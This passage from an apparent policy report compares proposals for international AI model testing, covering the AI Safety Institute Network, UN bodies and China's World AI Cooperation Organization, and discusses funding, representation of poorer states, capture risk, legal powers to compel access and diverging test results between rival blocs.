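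The Network's members would share information about threats and support cross-border response teams. Switzerland, Singapore or the UK could host private channels. The proposal is for countries other than the United States and China. Chatham House thinks these countries would gain less by aligning with one of the two than by joining the Network, because an alliance would not guarantee them access to the best models in an emergency.

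This plan needs no treaty, and the institutes could add useful information. If criminals attacked a port with a model that the British institute had tested, the institute's staff could tell the port's defenders how the model usually proceeds and which of its safeguards had failed before. National cyber agencies, which already do most of the emergency work, could pass this information on.

But the Network has no known staff on call at night. Its members would also have to agree, before an attack, on who may declare an emergency and what each member would then disclose.

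### Plans at the UN and in China

In August 2025, a UN resolution created two bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, they are to share good practice, make countries' rules more compatible, report on major incidents and provide scientific advice. Their tasks do not include testing models. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) says the UN brought together all 193 member states.

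The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes using the Dialogue to agree on a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with annexes for governments to negotiate. It also calls for shared scientific capacity while letting countries keep their sovereignty.

China has started a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the countries that signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, which gives the organisation a firmer legal basis than the Network has. The organisation's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation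 Organization* (2026). As far as is known, China has not publicly given it a role in testing models.

### Who would do what

The proposals are vaguest about data and money, so the entries marked "probably" are inferences.

| Proposal | Who chooses methods | Who runs tests | Who holds data | Who pays | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat for the Network | Members, with the secretariat's help | Each institute, with some specialising | Probably each institute | Members, perhaps in proportion to GDP | Countries outside the Network, unless a body like the UN hosts it |
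| Tiered membership | Core members, by vote | Each institute | Probably each institute, with the most sensitive material kept among close allies | A joint fund | Countries without an established institute get no vote |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | The new institution | Qualified independent evaluators | Not specified | Not specified | No UN member in principle |
| Agency like the IAEA | The agency | National institutes, with checks by the agency | The agency | Member governments | Governments that reject the treaty |
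| Distributed expertise | Centres, through common standards | National and regional centres | Probably each centre | Probably each country | Countries without an accredited centre |
| Network prepared for crises | Members, as now | Each institute, as now | Members, which share information on threats | Not specified | Countries outside the Network |
| Common framework through the UN | Governments, by negotiation | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | No UN member |
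| Chinese organisation | No known role | No known role | No known role | Probably member governments | Countries that do not join |

### A voice for weaker states

In 2024 the UN found that 118 countries belonged to none of the main AI governance initiatives, while only seven, all of them rich, belonged to every one. A body open to all UN members would give those 118 a vote on which dangers to test for first, whereas the Network offers them no way to join.

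Poorer countries with a vote but no testers of their own would still be relying on evidence from American, British and Chinese laboratories, though. At a UN summit in July 2026, an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how poorer countries could get real power instead of "a performative seat at the table". She began by conceding that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

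Defenders of a central body can point to the 2011 influenza framework, which poorer countries won in the World Health Assembly, where every member has a vote. But Indonesia had leverage because it could withhold virus samples. Most countries without an AI institute have less to bargain with, so they would need to secure a training budget in the founding agreement, before the larger countries get what they want.

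### Slowness and capture

The Stack considers the UN's pace on AI unprecedented for that organisation, but the next conference, meant to move towards international regulation, will not take place until May 2027, 21 months after the resolution. AI models are improving faster than that. In the seven months from April 2026, the best models went from sometimes completing the British institute's easier cyber range to breaking into Zero Energy every time.

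The WHO's members leave the choice of vaccine viruses to a few laboratory directors. Governments could similarly set an AI body's mandate and budget and let its technical staff revise the tests without a vote on each one. This would not help with decisions that are political from the start, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold that obliges governments to meet.

A central body could also come to serve a large funder, the host government or the companies it tests. IAPS would limit companies to observer status for this reason, but it notes that critics already accuse national institutes of being too close to AI companies. The danger therefore exists without a central body too, but having several institutes limits the harm. If a company won over the staff of one national institute, testers elsewhere with access to the model might still publish a bad result. There would be no other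 testers to do this if the company won over a central body that did all the testing.

### The power to compel access

Neither the Network nor the institution proposed in the September call could make a developer hand over a model. The call's signatories want testing before release to be mandatory, but that would require a law. The United States has so far preferred an accord with AI companies that President Trump described as "morally binding". Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

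Members of a loose network could each pass a law making testing a condition of sale, as the EU has done. If Australia, Canada, Japan and the UK did so and agreed to accept one another's results, a developer would need only one test to enter their large combined market. Like the EU's law, these laws would not apply to a model kept off those markets, and the US government could still forbid a developer to comply.

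The best argument for a central body with legal powers is that a treaty ratified by the United States could rule out such a ban. That is still hypothetical, since the United States has not signed even the September call. The countries that did sign could create the body without the United States, but they would have no more power over an American developer than their own laws already give them.

### Two blocs with different results

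Suppose a bank in Kazakhstan wants to use an AI model for customer service. A laboratory linked to the Shanghai organisation reports that the model complied with 4% of 500 requests for help with fraud. An institute in the Network reports that it complied with 12% of another 500. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large, but the bank cannot tell whether one of them was lenient for political reasons, used weaker prompts or tested in a different language.

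This is only a possibility at present, because the Shanghai organisation is not known to test anything. Belonging to the same network would not prevent such gaps either. The American and British reading scores in the 2024 pilot were far apart only because the prompts differed. If the model was open-weight and both laboratories in the example published their prompts and settings, a third laboratory could repeat both tests and find the cause. This would be much harder for a closed American model, since the laboratory linked to Shanghai would probably have only the public version with its safeguards on.

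Rivals may also look harder for each other's faults. A Chinese tester has more reason than a British one to publish a weakness in an American model, and the reverse holds for Chinese models. Buyers could benefit from both sets of results, as long as each side published enough of its method for others to check.

Technical cooperation between the blocs is possible. Chinese, Russian and American laboratories all serve as collaborating centres in the influenza network, and Kazakhstan signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Finnish-Norwegian call. At their summit in May 2026, the United States and China said they would reopen their official talks on AI safety, which had been suspended since 2024. Testers on each side could start by running the same harmless questions on the same open-weight model, which either side could download without the other's permission.
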